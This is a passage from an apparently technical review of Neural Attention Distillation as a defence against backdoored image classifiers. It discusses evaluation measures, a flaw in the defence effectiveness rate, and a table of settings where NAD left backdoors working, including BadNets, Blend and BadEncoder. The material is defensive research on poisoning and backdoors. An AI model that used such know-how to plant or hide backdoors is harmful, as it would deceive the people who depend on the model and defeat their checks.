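*BackdoorBench* reports a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. After a successful repair, the network should classify a triggered image of a frog as a frog, but the ASR falls just as much if the network classifies it as a horse.

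For BadNets on PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% poisoning, NAD left a robust accuracy of 88.71%, close to the clean accuracy of 89.87%, so the trigger had little effect. For SIG on MobileNet with 5% poisoning, the ASR alone overstates the repair. NAD reduced it from 96.22% to 1.90%, but robust accuracy was only 35.63%, compared with a clean accuracy of 80.44%. The network assigned over 60% of the striped images to wrong classes other than the attacker's target.

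This could mean that part of the backdoor remains and still disrupts the network, or that the stripes make the pictures hard for any network to recognise. Results for the clean-label attack give some support to the second explanation. No defence in the PreAct-ResNet18 tests raised robust accuracy against it above 65%, and on DenseNet, where the 5% attack barely worked (an ASR of 13.72%), robust accuracy was only 52.01% before any repair. Separating the two causes would require testing the same triggered images on a network that never had the backdoor.

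Wu and colleagues also combine the fall in ASR and the fall in accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}$$

The falls in ASR and accuracy are both fractions between 0 and 1. In the 5% tests, NAD scores 0.91 against BadNets and 0.50 against Blend, where it achieved nothing, so an untouched network also scores 0.5. The score can rank a useless network above an unrepaired one. A network that labels every image as a frog would score 0.58 against Blend, because its ASR would fall by slightly more than its accuracy.

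The strength of the test trigger also matters. Wu and colleagues trained networks on Blend triggers of different strengths and found that a network trained on a faint trigger also responded to stronger versions of it, while one trained on a strong trigger did not respond well to fainter versions. A repaired network might therefore no longer respond to the original trigger but still respond to a stronger one. They tested only unrepaired networks, but adding a stronger trigger to the evaluation would take little extra work.

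None of these measures shows whether the backdoor would return, because both large comparisons tested the network as it was after the repair. Zhu and colleagues' retraining test revived most of the backdoors they tried, but it did not include NAD. Finding out whether distillation removes a backdoor or only suppresses it would require running that test on a NAD student.

### Where NAD has failed

The failures below differ in how easily a defender would notice them. When accuracy collapses, the defender can see the problem and discard the network. In the other cases, the repaired network looks fine on clean images, but the backdoor still works. The last column shows whether the testers had a method of their own to promote.

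| Condition | Result after NAD | Tested by | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, default settings | Severe loss of accuracy on all four networks | Abad and colleagues | No |
| Traffic signs on a small VGG, published settings | Accuracy of 10–48% | Zeng and colleagues | I-BAU |
| CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned, PreAct-ResNet18, fixed settings | ASR of 50–99% for seven of eight attacks, accuracy of 92–93% | Wu and colleagues | No new method |
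| BadNets with 10% poisoned, on DenseNet-161 instead of PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR of 68.73% instead of 2.14%, accuracy of 82.28% | Wu and colleagues | No new method |
| Blend on traffic signs, beta chosen by clean accuracy | ASR of 99.1%, accuracy of 96.2% | *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* | Yes |
| Trigger that works only on cats | ASR of up to 43.09%, against 0.78% or less for the same patch on every class | Zhang and colleagues | No |
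| Clean set cut from 5% to 1% | Average ASR of 35.93%, against 7.22% | Li and colleagues | NAD itself |
| Poisoned encoders, BadEncoder attack | Average ASR of 27.50%, against 21.60% for the teacher alone | Han and colleagues | Variants of distillation |
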